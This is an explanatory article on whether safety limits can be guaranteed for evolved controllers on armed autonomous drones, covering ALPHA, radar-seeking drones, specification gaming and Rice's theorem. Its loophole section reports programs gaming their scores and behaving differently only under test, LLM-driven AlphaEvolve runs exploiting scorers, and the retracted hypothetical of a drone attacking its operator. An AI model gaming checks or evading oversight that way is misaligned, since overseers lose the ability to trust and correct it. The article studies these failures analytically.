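# Can Safety Limits Be Guaranteed for Evolved Controllers on Armed Autonomous Aircraft?

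## What is an evolved controller, and what would it do on an armed aircraft?

An evolved controller is control software produced by an evolutionary algorithm rather than written by programmers. The algorithm generates many candidate programs, tests each one (nearly always in a simulator), keeps those that score best and makes altered copies of them for the next round. Researchers have used this method since the 1990s to produce software for wheeled and walking robots. On an armed aircraft, the evolved software might decide where to fly, how to dodge a missile or when to fire one.

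An armed autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Anyone who lets software control one will want safety limits, such as that it must never leave an agreed area, fly below a set height or release a weapon without permission. If a person wrote the software, a reviewer can ask them why a line is there. An evolved program has no programmer who chose each line, so the people responsible for it need another reason to believe it will respect the limits.

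### The evolutionary loop

Most evolutionary algorithms follow the same cycle.

1. The algorithm writes a starting population of candidates at random, often several hundred. Most of them are useless.
2. Each candidate flies in the simulator. A fitness function, the formula that scores candidates, turns the record of the flight into a number.
3. The algorithm selects parents, favouring high scores. In tournament selection it draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them, so a mediocre one still gets through now and then.
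4. It builds new candidates from the parents. Crossover joins parts of two parents, and mutation changes a small part of one at random.
5. The new candidates go back to step 2, and the cycle runs for hundreds of generations. Engineers then pick a controller from the final population.

The designer can influence this loop in only a few ways. Barlow's master's thesis, *Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), presents this as the appeal, because the human specifies high-level goals and evolution works out the behaviour. People still make many choices outside the search, and *GA-Agent* (2026) lists those that determine whether it works in practice, including the population size, the number of generations, the range allowed for each parameter and the weight of each competing goal. But evolution does not select for something the designer cares about unless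 the score, the simulator or these settings reflect it.

### Program trees, fuzzy rules and neural networks

The form of the controller determines what the algorithm varies. One form is a program tree, a small program in which the branching points hold tests ("is the signal coming from the left?") and the ends of the branches hold actions ("turn left"). Crossover cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another.

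A fuzzy rule set consists of if-then rules over words such as "close" and "far". The words overlap, so a target at some middle distance might count as partly close and partly far, and the rules for both then contribute to the output. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen, Kivelevitch and colleagues, 2015) shows how to encode such rules so that evolution can change them. Two inputs with three grades each have nine possible combinations, so nine rules cover every case. If a digit stands for each rule's output, the whole rule set can be written as a string such as 012123133, and changing one digit changes one rule.

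The third form is the neural network, which consists of simple units and behaves according to the numerical strength of the connections between them. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) reports that networks in a simulated racing game cut lap times by up to 32 per cent from their starting performance and took corners much as a human driver would. An engineer inspecting one of these networks would see only connection strengths, with no written rule for taking corners.

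Trees and rules are easier to read, and some recent work presents readability as its main advantage. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model varies the programs and produces ordinary code for landing a simulated craft. The code has separate logic for high, middle and low altitude, and an engineer can inspect and edit its thresholds. The best program succeeded only 70 per cent of the time. Readable code can still be unexpected. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which used a language model to evolve strategies for an adversarial game, lists six mechanisms that were absent from the starting programs. One tries 23 headings at every step and simulates the next second and a half of each.

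### A drone that seeks a radar

Gregory Barlow of Carnegie Mellon University and Choong Oh of the US Naval Research Laboratory evolved program trees that steer a fixed-wing drone to a radar transmitter and then keep it circling there, for surveillance or jamming. *Evolved Navigation Control for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2008) describes the work in detail.

The evolved tree is deliberately limited to choosing a desired roll angle, the sideways bank that makes an aircraft turn. It does this once a second, using the strength of the radar signal, its rate of change, the direction it comes from (with an error of about 10 degrees either way) and the drone's position. The tree can change the roll by 10 degrees for a hard turn or 2 for a shallow one, level the wings, or leave the roll alone. The roll can never exceed 45 degrees. An ordinary autopilot carries out the roll and holds the speed at 80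 knots and the height at 3,000 feet, which the tree cannot change.

Each simulated flight lasts four hours in a square 100 nautical miles on a side, and the drone and radar are placed at random each time. Barlow and Oh added noise to the sensors because a controller that evolves in a perfect simulator can come to depend on that perfection, and then fail when it flies in the real world. The difference between the simulator and the real world is known as the reality gap.

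They scored the candidates on four measures. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of one-second steps, $d_0$ is the starting distance to the radar, and $d_i$ and $\varphi_i$ are the distance and roll angle at step $i$. $N$ is the number of steps spent "in range", meaning within 10 nautical miles of the radar.

| Measure | How the simulator computes it | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised distance | $\frac{1}{T}\sum (d_i/d_0)^2$ over all steps | low |
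| Circling distance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum d_i^2$ over steps in range | low |
| Level time | number of steps out of range with the wings level for two steps running | high |
| Turn cost | $\frac{1}{T}\sum \lvert\varphi_i-\varphi_{i-1}\rvert$ over steps where the roll changes by more than 10° | low |

*Incremental Evolution of Autonomous Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Barlow, Oh and Grant, 2004) describes runs of 600 generations. The first 200 scored candidates on distance alone, so that they would evolve to reach the radar before anything else. Each generation had 500 candidates, and each score averaged 30 flights, which makes 15,000 flights per generation. One run therefore took about nine million flights, or 36 million hours of simulated flying, on a cluster of 92 processors. Nobody watches that much flying, so the fitness function is the only check on nearly all of it.

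Usually no single controller is best on all four measures. The algorithm ranks a candidate highly if every candidate that beats it on one measure does worse on another, so a run ends with 500 controllers that make different trade-offs, and people have to decide which are acceptable. Barlow and Oh required, among other things, an average circling distance under 2 nautical miles and very few sharp turns. For a stationary radar that transmitted all the time, 45 of 50 runs produced at least one acceptable controller. For a radar that moved and transmitted intermittently, only 16 of 50 did, and training in stages from easier radars to harder ones raised that to 37.

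When the other measures were left out and only distance was scored, the drone flew to the radar in what looked like a straight line, but it banked sharply right or left at every time step. It almost never flew level, and every turn exceeded 10 degrees. On a real aircraft, this sort of flying wastes range and can end in a stall. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the score did not penalize violent turning.

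Adding one more measure fixed one fault but left others. Distance plus turn cost gave gentler turns but more erratic circles. Distance plus level time gave long level stretches, but with poor circling and many sharp turns. Only all four measures together produced the flying that Barlow and Oh wanted, and even then the formulas have gaps. Turn cost counts only changes of more than 10 degrees in a second, and a single hard turn is exactly 10, so a drone could make one every second without adding to its turn cost. The level-time measure would discourage this on the way to the radar, but it stops counting once the drone is in range. The simulated drone could also leave the 100-mile square, and no measure penalized it for doing so.

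These gaps did no harm, because nobody had asked for a boundary and the drone existed only in software. In 2004 Barlow and colleagues said the next stage would be flights on real drones. The 2008 chapter reports simulated robustness tests and a transfer to a small wheeled robot, which drove to a loudspeaker and circled it in ten trials. It does not report any flights on real drones.

### ALPHA: an evolved controller with missiles

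ALPHA goes further, since its evolved rules also decide when to shoot. Psibernetix, a small Ohio company, began work on it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015 to give pilots a capable opponent to train against in a simulator.

It grew out of LETHA, an earlier system for a squadron of simulated drones that had to defend themselves with lasers and missiles on the way to their targets. Ernest and colleagues gave LETHA 100 points for completing the mission, 20 for each critical target, 10 for each enemy threat destroyed and 2 for using the laser on an incoming missile. They deducted 40 for losing an aircraft, which also ended the mission. They noticed that the squadron was sometimes destroyed because it was saving ammunition, in one case with a single threat left, full stocks of missiles and the exit close by. They therefore added a set of rules that governs how freely the squadron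 uses its weapons.

These systems take the form of a tree because a single rule set for the whole task would be too large. For LETHA, it would have needed a string of roughly 660 trillion digits, whereas eight small fuzzy rule sets, each handling one sub-decision and some passing their results to others, needed 448. Psibernetix calls this arrangement a genetic fuzzy tree. ALPHA uses a larger one, with branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and "defensiveness", a running estimate of how threatened each aircraft is.

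Ernest, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe a mission in which ALPHA flies four aircraft against two. Its opponents have more missiles, with longer range, and the support of a radar aircraft that covers every direction. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs and controls both the movement and firing of all four aircraft. Candidate versions first fought an older Air Force program and later fought fixed copies of ALPHA. The score rose with kills and accuracy and fell with misses and losses. It also fell continuously for defensiveness, so a narrow escape scored worse than a mission in which the enemy never got close.

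The engineers write that they designed this fitness function "to completely capture the meaning of good behavior". The example of the radar-seeking drone makes that hard to accept as more than an aim. The terms they describe cover winning quickly and staying out of danger. None of them concerns where the aircraft may fly or whose permission it needs to fire, though a sparring partner in a simulator didn't need such terms.

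In one of the tactics they show, an aircraft on the northern flank fires a missile that is not meant to hit. The shot forces the enemy to break away in a particular direction. An aircraft on the southern flank, whose launch computer had rated its own shot as easy to evade, then fires into the enemy's new path. Anyone drafting a limit on when such an aircraft may fire would have to consider shots meant to redirect the enemy as well as shots meant to hit.

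In October 2015, Gene Lee tested ALPHA by taking manual control of the opposing side. Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and former air battle manager, had taught adversary tactics and had found the older Air Force program easy to beat. Against the mature version of ALPHA, Lee scored no kills in repeated attempts and lost every engagement. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), the University of Cincinnati's account, reports that ALPHA later beat other experts, even with deliberate handicaps on its aircraft's speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

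The result is impressive, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Ernest and Cohen call their findings preliminary and don't say how many engagements were flown. Lee co-authored the paper and had helped Psibernetix work out ALPHA's tactics, so human coaching as well as evolution shaped the system that won. ALPHA also had twice as many aircraft. Still, the episode establishes that a controller produced by an evolutionary process can handle weapons well enough to defeat an experienced officer in a detailed simulation.

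### Building it right and building the right thing

The ALPHA paper distinguishes verification from validation, which Ernest and Cohen summarize as "did I build it right?" and "did I build the right thing?" Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, the exact written statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people need from the system.

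The distance-only drone shows the difference between verification and validation. If the specification is "reach the radar quickly", the lurching controller passes verification. It fails validation because the people who wrote the specification also wanted the aircraft to stay in the air. Psibernetix argues that fuzzy rules suit mathematical verification unusually well, but even a flawless proof would establish only that the controller meets its specification.

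### Evolution, reinforcement learning and adaptation in flight

Much of the recent work on air combat uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, and people easily confuse the two. In reinforcement learning, a controller receives rewards as it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller's parameters in the direction that should bring more reward. A typical evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to controllers, compares their total scores and keeps the best ones, without computing a direction for the changes.

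The methods also mix. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, train a neural network by reinforcement learning for simulated two-against-two missile combat. Every 20 training episodes their system makes five altered copies of the network and has each one fight ten engagements. If the best copy beats the main network by a set margin, the system blends its parameters in:

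$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta + \tau\,\theta_{\text{elite}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the main network's parameters, $\theta_{\text{elite}}$ for those of the best copy and $\tau$ for the size of the step. The network chooses among ten actions, and the tenth is "launch missile". During training its win rate settled at about 90 per cent.

Evolution and reinforcement learning both push a controller towards whatever the score rewards. Cases of reinforcement learning exploiting a bad score are therefore relevant to evolved controllers, but they are not evidence about evolution itself and should be labelled as reinforcement learning.

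Barlow and Oh's controllers, and LETHA's, evolve before deployment and are then fixed. LETHA's finished controllers are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. Other flight software keeps changing in the air. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) surveys work that includes flight tests of the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, whose control system adapted to a simulated failure of a stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. Such adaptation can save a damaged aircraft, but it also means that the software in flight may differ from what engineers tested.

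ALPHA falls between these cases. It changes the range at which it fires if its opponents keep evading its missiles, and its makers planned for it to keep learning during missions. An inspector would need to know which parts of such a controller can change, and by how much.

### Does any weapon in service use one?

As far as public sources show, no. No weapon in service is on record as using an evolved controller.

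None of the nearest candidates has been shown flying an armed aircraft. Barlow and Oh reported no flights. Li and colleagues have worked only in simulation and leave tests of the transfer to reality for later. ALPHA remained a research tool and a training opponent. In June 2019 the French defence company Thales bought Psibernetix to help create "Certifiable AI" for safety-critical uses. Its announcement mentions no weapon, and Defense Daily's *Thales Expands on Psibernetix AI for Smarter Fighter Pilot Training Software* (2019) describes Thales engineers reworking the algorithms for pilot training. Learned controllers of another kind, trained by reinforcement learning, have flown on military aircraft. Seapower reported that General Atomics let one fly its MQ-20A Avenger drone for close to 30 minutes in September 2022.

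Evolved controllers may have been used on armed aircraft in secret, and a manufacturer might use an evolutionary algorithm to tune a few settings in otherwise conventional software without thinking it worth announcing. But they have no combat record, so the case for or against trusting them on armed aircraft has to rest on simulations, unarmed machines and other kinds of controller.

### Where a safety limit can sit

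If someone wanted to put such a controller on an armed aircraft and forbid it from crossing a line on the map, they could put the prohibition in any of four places.

The easiest way to impose a boundary is to penalise crossing it in the fitness function. But evolution will still favour crossing whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. In LETHA's scoring table, losing an aircraft deducted as many points as two critical targets earned, and also forfeited the bonus for finishing. The penalty also applies only during evolution. Once the aircraft is in service, all that remains is whatever habit the penalty produced. The simulation of Li and colleagues similarly counts an aircraft as destroyed if it touches the edge of the battlefield, so training favours networks that keep away from the edge, although touching a real border doesn't in itself destroy an aircraft.

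Designers can instead build the limit into the controller. LETHA contains one rule that evolution could not change, which makes the controller select the other weapon if either the laser or the missile supply is exhausted. Barlow and Oh's trees have a stronger protection. Their vocabulary includes no command to change height, so no mutation can produce a tree that orders a dive. Leaving an action out works well when the aircraft never needs it, but an aircraft whose job is to fire weapons must be able to fire them. Its limit has to be a condition on firing, which someone must specify correctly.

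The third option is a safety monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the controller's commands in flight and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Its designers need to understand the evolved program's commands but not the program itself. The monitor must detect an unsafe command in time, which is fairly easy when the limit is a minimum height and much harder when the danger is a missile aimed at the wrong vehicle.

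Finally, a person can enforce the limit by approving each weapon release. An aircraft that always waits for this approval is no longer an armed autonomous aircraft in the sense used here. It also gives up much of what makes ALPHA attractive, and in air combat a better controller loses more by waiting for a human. Ernest and Cohen estimate that a human takes 0.15 to 0.30 seconds to react to something seen, not counting time to think, while ALPHA can reassess a fight and redirect four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds.

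## How have evolved programs got around the limits set for them?

Since evolved controllers have no combat record, the evidence on this question comes from simulated creatures, small robots and ordinary software.

Much of the evidence is in one collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). It contains 32 first-hand stories, gathered by asking researchers in the field about evolved programs that had surprised them. The paper sorts the stories into four groups, two of which consist mostly of loopholes, which are ways to score well on a test or pass a check while defeating its purpose. The loopholes have different causes, so fixing one kind may leave the others open.

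### Errors in the simulator

The case closest to military flying dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to evolve software to control the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Hard braking strains the hook, the cable, the aircraft and the pilot, so the fitness function favoured low forces.

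Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the algorithm almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The cause was an overflow. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too big for that space can roll over to zero, like an old car's mileage counter. Some controllers braked so violently that the calculated force rolled over, so the simulator recorded no force and awarded a perfect score.

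The fitness function discouraged excessive force, but controllers that applied enough force to cause an overflow got the best scores. Feldt (2002) evolved 80 versions of a controller for brakes that stop landing aircraft and, in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, saw little potential in the procedure for developing real fault-tolerant software.

Other simulators had subtler errors. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, using a simulator that advanced time in steps and estimated the motion in between. The estimates were good at ordinary speeds, but errors built up when a body part moved fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, and the resulting errors added energy that propelled them quickly through the water.

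Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator corrected this each time by pushing the robot upwards, and the repeated pushes made it vibrate quickly across the floor. Because the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot's design, selection could favour designs that made the simulator less accurate.

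Evolving on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the result can depend on the particular hardware and the conditions it evolved in. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Some components had no connection to the main circuit, and an engineer reading the circuit diagram would have dismissed them as irrelevant, but performance got worse when Thompson disabled them.

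### Limits kept only to the letter

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes altered copies of a program and scores each copy by the number of tests it passes. Researchers capped the processor time each copy could use so that none would run forever. Some copies then slept indefinitely. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these copies never reached the cap and never finished.

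Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved "repair" always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The test measured a property that usually accompanies correct sorting, but the surviving program had that property without sorting anything.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test then had nothing to compare the output with and gave perfect scores to that candidate and to other broken programs in the population. A limit on weapon release would have the same weakness if the software checked a stored "permission granted" value that the controller could change.

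Repairing a rule can open a new loophole. Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. They still didn't jump, but their scores were nearly ten times better than before.

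Removing an ability is a stronger limit than penalising its use, but this has failed too. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled the gripper on a robot arm so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box clumsily around a table. The evolved movements struck the box in a way that forced the fingers apart, and the gripper then held it firmly. Removing a command blocks only one way of reaching an outcome. Barlow and Oh's distance-only drone had no command to dive, but a stall caused by its violent banking would still have made a real aircraft lose height.

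### Checks that a program can recognise

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University worked with digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. They need no fitness function, because the organisms that copy themselves fastest fill the population. The system ran an organism's code faster if it performed certain computing tasks, so that organism multiplied faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, which required keeping their replication speed constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted the mutant.

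Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas the inputs in the main population varied. Some mutants contained code that halted replication when those inputs appeared. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so they passed. Back in the population, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

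Giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment helped, but rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs such a task with probability $p$ on any one occasion passes the test with probability $1-p$, because the test catches it only if it performs the task during the test. At $p = 1/2$, about 500 of 1,000 such mutants pass and can then use the task to multiply faster than their neighbours. Losing the other half matters little because the survivors copy themselves.

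More tests would be of limited help, because an organism that rarely performs the task can still pass them. If an organism performs the task with probability $p$ in each test, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. With ten tests, an organism that performs the task half the time passes about once in a thousand tries, while one that performs it 1 per cent of the time passes in about 90 per cent of tries.

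Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms no longer had a separate test environment to recognise, and performing the task only rarely did not protect them once it made their lineage faster. The equivalent for an aircraft would be to enforce the limit on every flight as well as in trials. But Ofria could wait for an organism to show the unwanted behaviour before deleting it, whereas an aircraft has to be stopped before it fires a missile.

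Tests can contain patterns that their designers never notice. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, by trial and error, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly all of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem. If every trial of a drone uses the same range, map coordinates and dummy targets, its makers face the same kind of risk.

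### Why this needs no intention

Evolution has no foresight or intention, as Lehman and colleagues point out, though they freely use words like "cheating" and "playing dead" for Ofria's organisms. The organisms needed neither to get past the check. Mutation produced many kinds of organism, and the check itself selected for those that could pass it, by deleting the ones that replicated quickly during the test and leaving the ones that replicated quickly only at other times.

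The number of candidates also matters, because rare quirks are more likely to appear in a large run. A run like Barlow and Oh's scores 300,000 candidates, so a quirk that appears in one in 100,000 would turn up about three times. If the quirk raises the score, selection spreads it to more candidates.

Some behaviours are also much easier to find than others. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The standard solution is to steer by small corrections to left and right, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning in loops. They found that a huge range of settings produces spinning, while very few provide the delicate balance that the standard solution needs. Spinning worked well and coped better with differences between robots. But the same reasoning applies to loopholes. If a thousand settings exploit an error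 for every one that does the job properly, a random search will probably find the error first.

An inspector who searched an evolved controller for signs of a hostile purpose could therefore find none and still miss the loophole.

### When a language model proposes the changes

In some recent systems, a language model replaces random mutation. One of these produced the readable landing program in *Code Evolution for Control*, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is another. The model's changes draw on the large amount of human code it has learned from, so loopholes found this way are only indirect evidence about controllers like Barlow and Oh's.

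In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and call exploitation of the scoring function "a frequent failure pattern". AlphaEvolve cannot modify that function, but one user described a program that changed what "length" meant for a list. The developers had listed the loopholes they already knew about, and an AI reviewer checked each experiment for them before it started. This caught many of the usual loopholes, but others still commonly emerged during the runs. One mathematician said that experiments that seemed to be doing well were often "cheating".

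*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports how often a second model flagged evolved programs as exploits. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, for which the best human result is 2.634. When a strong model evolved programs without any check for exploits, the top score exceeded ten billion. The researchers then had the second model inspect every candidate. It flagged 7.8 per cent as exploits in one arrangement and 16.6 per cent in another, where the strong model could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs evolved by a weaker model.

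Those percentages come from one problem and two runs of each arrangement, and they depend on the judgement of the inspecting model. The weaker model also produced only about 100 candidates per run. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that better models will solve the problem. The ten-billion scores were easy to catch because the researchers could throw out anything above 3, but that filter would have missed an exploit that raised the score from 2.636 to 2.637.

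Some of the gaps are mundane. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving programs that choose which parts of a text a language model keeps in its limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that the amount kept matched the memory budget, and evolution produced programs that exploited this. The researchers had also used comments to mark the part of the file that evolution could change, but the evolution software did not enforce them, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them. The researchers discarded the program with the exploit and reported an earlier one.

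A mathematical condition may have to hold everywhere, for instance that a curve never drops below zero, but a computer often checks it only at selected points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited this gap. A simulator that checks a limit on position or height once a second has the same weakness. At 80 knots, Barlow and Oh's drone covers about 40 metres between checks.

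*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. It recommends removing any code that evolution does not need to change. Exploits also occur in safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists unintentional exploitation of the scorer among the problems of using AlphaEvolve to design safety detectors for a language model.

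### Gaak and the drone that "killed its operator"

One better-known story deserves less weight. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) reported that a small robot called Gaak got out of the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, after Noel Sharkey, the professor who led the experiment, left it alone for 15 minutes in a makeshift paddock. According to the report, it forced its way out, went down an access slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park. The report relies on Sharkey and the visitor, and neither describes seeing the robot leave.

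Gaak did belong to an evolving population. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* says that each robot carried computerised "genes" that determined where, when and how fast it moved. Every so often, the two robots with the most energy would each pass half their genes to a new robot, which would replace the weakest. An undated article, *hard wired for survival*, adds that the genes shaped simple neural networks and that Gaak was a "predator" that fed by draining the batteries of "prey" robots.

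The robots, then, had been evolving a way of moving around to find energy, and getting out of the building earned them none. The experiment had been running only since March, and it is unclear from the reports how many rounds of selection had taken place by June or whether Gaak's own network had come from one. A robot that roams in search of prey might push through a flimsy barrier and keep going without any evolved skill at escaping, and nobody put an unevolved robot in the paddock for comparison. The story has also grown in the retelling. In 2016 Oxford University's politics blog said that Gaak had crossed the car park to the M1 motorway, and drew lessons from this about weapons that learn.

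The drone story is even weaker evidence, because the event never happened. Robinson and Bridgewater reported it in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, which covers a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces their passage about a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to that passage, a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human had the final say on each attack. Because the human sometimes said no, the drone killed the human. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the human's orders.

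On 2 June the Society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson denying that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence that this one had taken place.

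Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the plot resembles what happened with Krcah's jumpers, where closing one loophole led to another. But the drone was imaginary, and even in the story it learned through reinforcement, not evolution. The War Zone also asked why anyone would only deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could block it outright.

### How far the evidence goes

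Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked 32 stories from 90 submissions. The stories prove that loopholes occur in many kinds of system and to competent people, but not how often. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, and some of the 32 stories are not about loopholes. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers tend to publish the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out earlier failures. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are.

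Defenders of evolved controllers can point out that the researchers usually found the loophole once they looked, and then closed it. Sims corrected the physics, Ofria found a check that worked, and GenProg's users changed their scores or banned certain behaviour until they got real repairs. One exception involved physicists who wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which their model did not rule out. They patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

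But most of these researchers investigated because a result seemed wrong. Feldt's scores were too good too soon, Krcah's creatures improved nearly tenfold, and Ofria's replication rates rose when they should have stayed flat. A loophole in a safety limit may produce no such sign. If a controller would cross a border only in a situation that the simulator never produces, it gets the same score as one that would never cross. The collection also leaves out loopholes that nobody noticed, and these can stay hidden for a long time. An evolved player of the 1980s arcade game Q*bert exploited a bug that the original developers had not known about, and raised the record score for such programs from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

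Lehman and colleagues advise engineers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look at their own designs as an adversary would. It is less clear whether anyone could list every loophole in advance. They report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, but still get comical results when they start work in a new simulator. A new aircraft or weapon would usually require a new simulator.

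## Can programmers list every loophole in advance?

Programmers almost certainly can't list every loophole in advance for any controller complicated enough to be worth evolving. Computer scientists proved decades ago that no general method can predict what every program will do. An evolutionary search also tries so many programs that it is likely to find loopholes its designers missed. But a safety limit doesn't always need such a list, because engineers can sometimes show that an aircraft cannot reach a forbidden outcome without knowing how a program might otherwise have caused it.

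### Why no checker works on every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem.

If the checker existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program would take a program's code and use the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If the checker predicts that it stops, the contrary program loops forever, and if the checker predicts that it runs forever, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, the checker's prediction is therefore wrong, because the contrary program does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

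Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do, not how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

"Never fires without permission" is such a property, and no checker can decide it for every controller. For any program, it is possible to write a controller that runs the program first, then fires without permission if the program ever stops. This controller respects the limit exactly when the program runs forever. A checker that could judge every controller could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

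Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a version only a few lines long. The program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below $4\times10^{18}$, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test run, the longest of which was a million steps. Anyone can read the code and see what it does, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

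Pérez-Acle also points out that a single forbidden act proves a program is unsafe, but no amount of watching can prove a program is safe if it can run forever.

### A railway switch and an armed drone

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) apply these results to armed robots. They wanted a case in which a machine fails even though one choice is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance.

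In one thought experiment, an engineer with a villainous past delivers the software for a railway switch. On some date, or after some sequence of signals, the software might send a train onto a track where people are working. She gives the source code to a robot guard, which must release her if the software is safe on every input and keep her in custody if it isn't. By Rice's theorem, no program for the guard can make the right decision for all the software she might deliver.

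Englert and colleagues show that the guard still faces the halting problem even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. Her switch software could read an input of length $n$, run any program $B$ for $n$ steps and then stop, sending the train towards the workers only if $B$ finished within those steps. Every run would be short, but there would be an input that kills the workers exactly when $B$ eventually stops. To know whether such an input exists, the guard would have to determine whether $B$ ever stops, which is the halting problem.

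In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and made whole convoys crash. The army sends out autonomous drones that land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the autopilot's program. The drones must use deadly force if the program is malicious, and only then. Englert and colleagues conclude that any computer-controlled weapon will, in some cases, fail to recognise which of two choices is moral.

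The mathematics is sound, but the example requires the drone to judge any program that an enemy might write, without ever answering "I can't tell". Most weapons have no such duty. Englert and colleagues call their railway case artificial and accept that such cases may be rare. They would prefer that nobody developed these weapons, and they worry that a government might use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. They also recommend that the law require manufacturers to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. That recommendation makes sense only if people can prove things about particular programs.

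### One program is not every program

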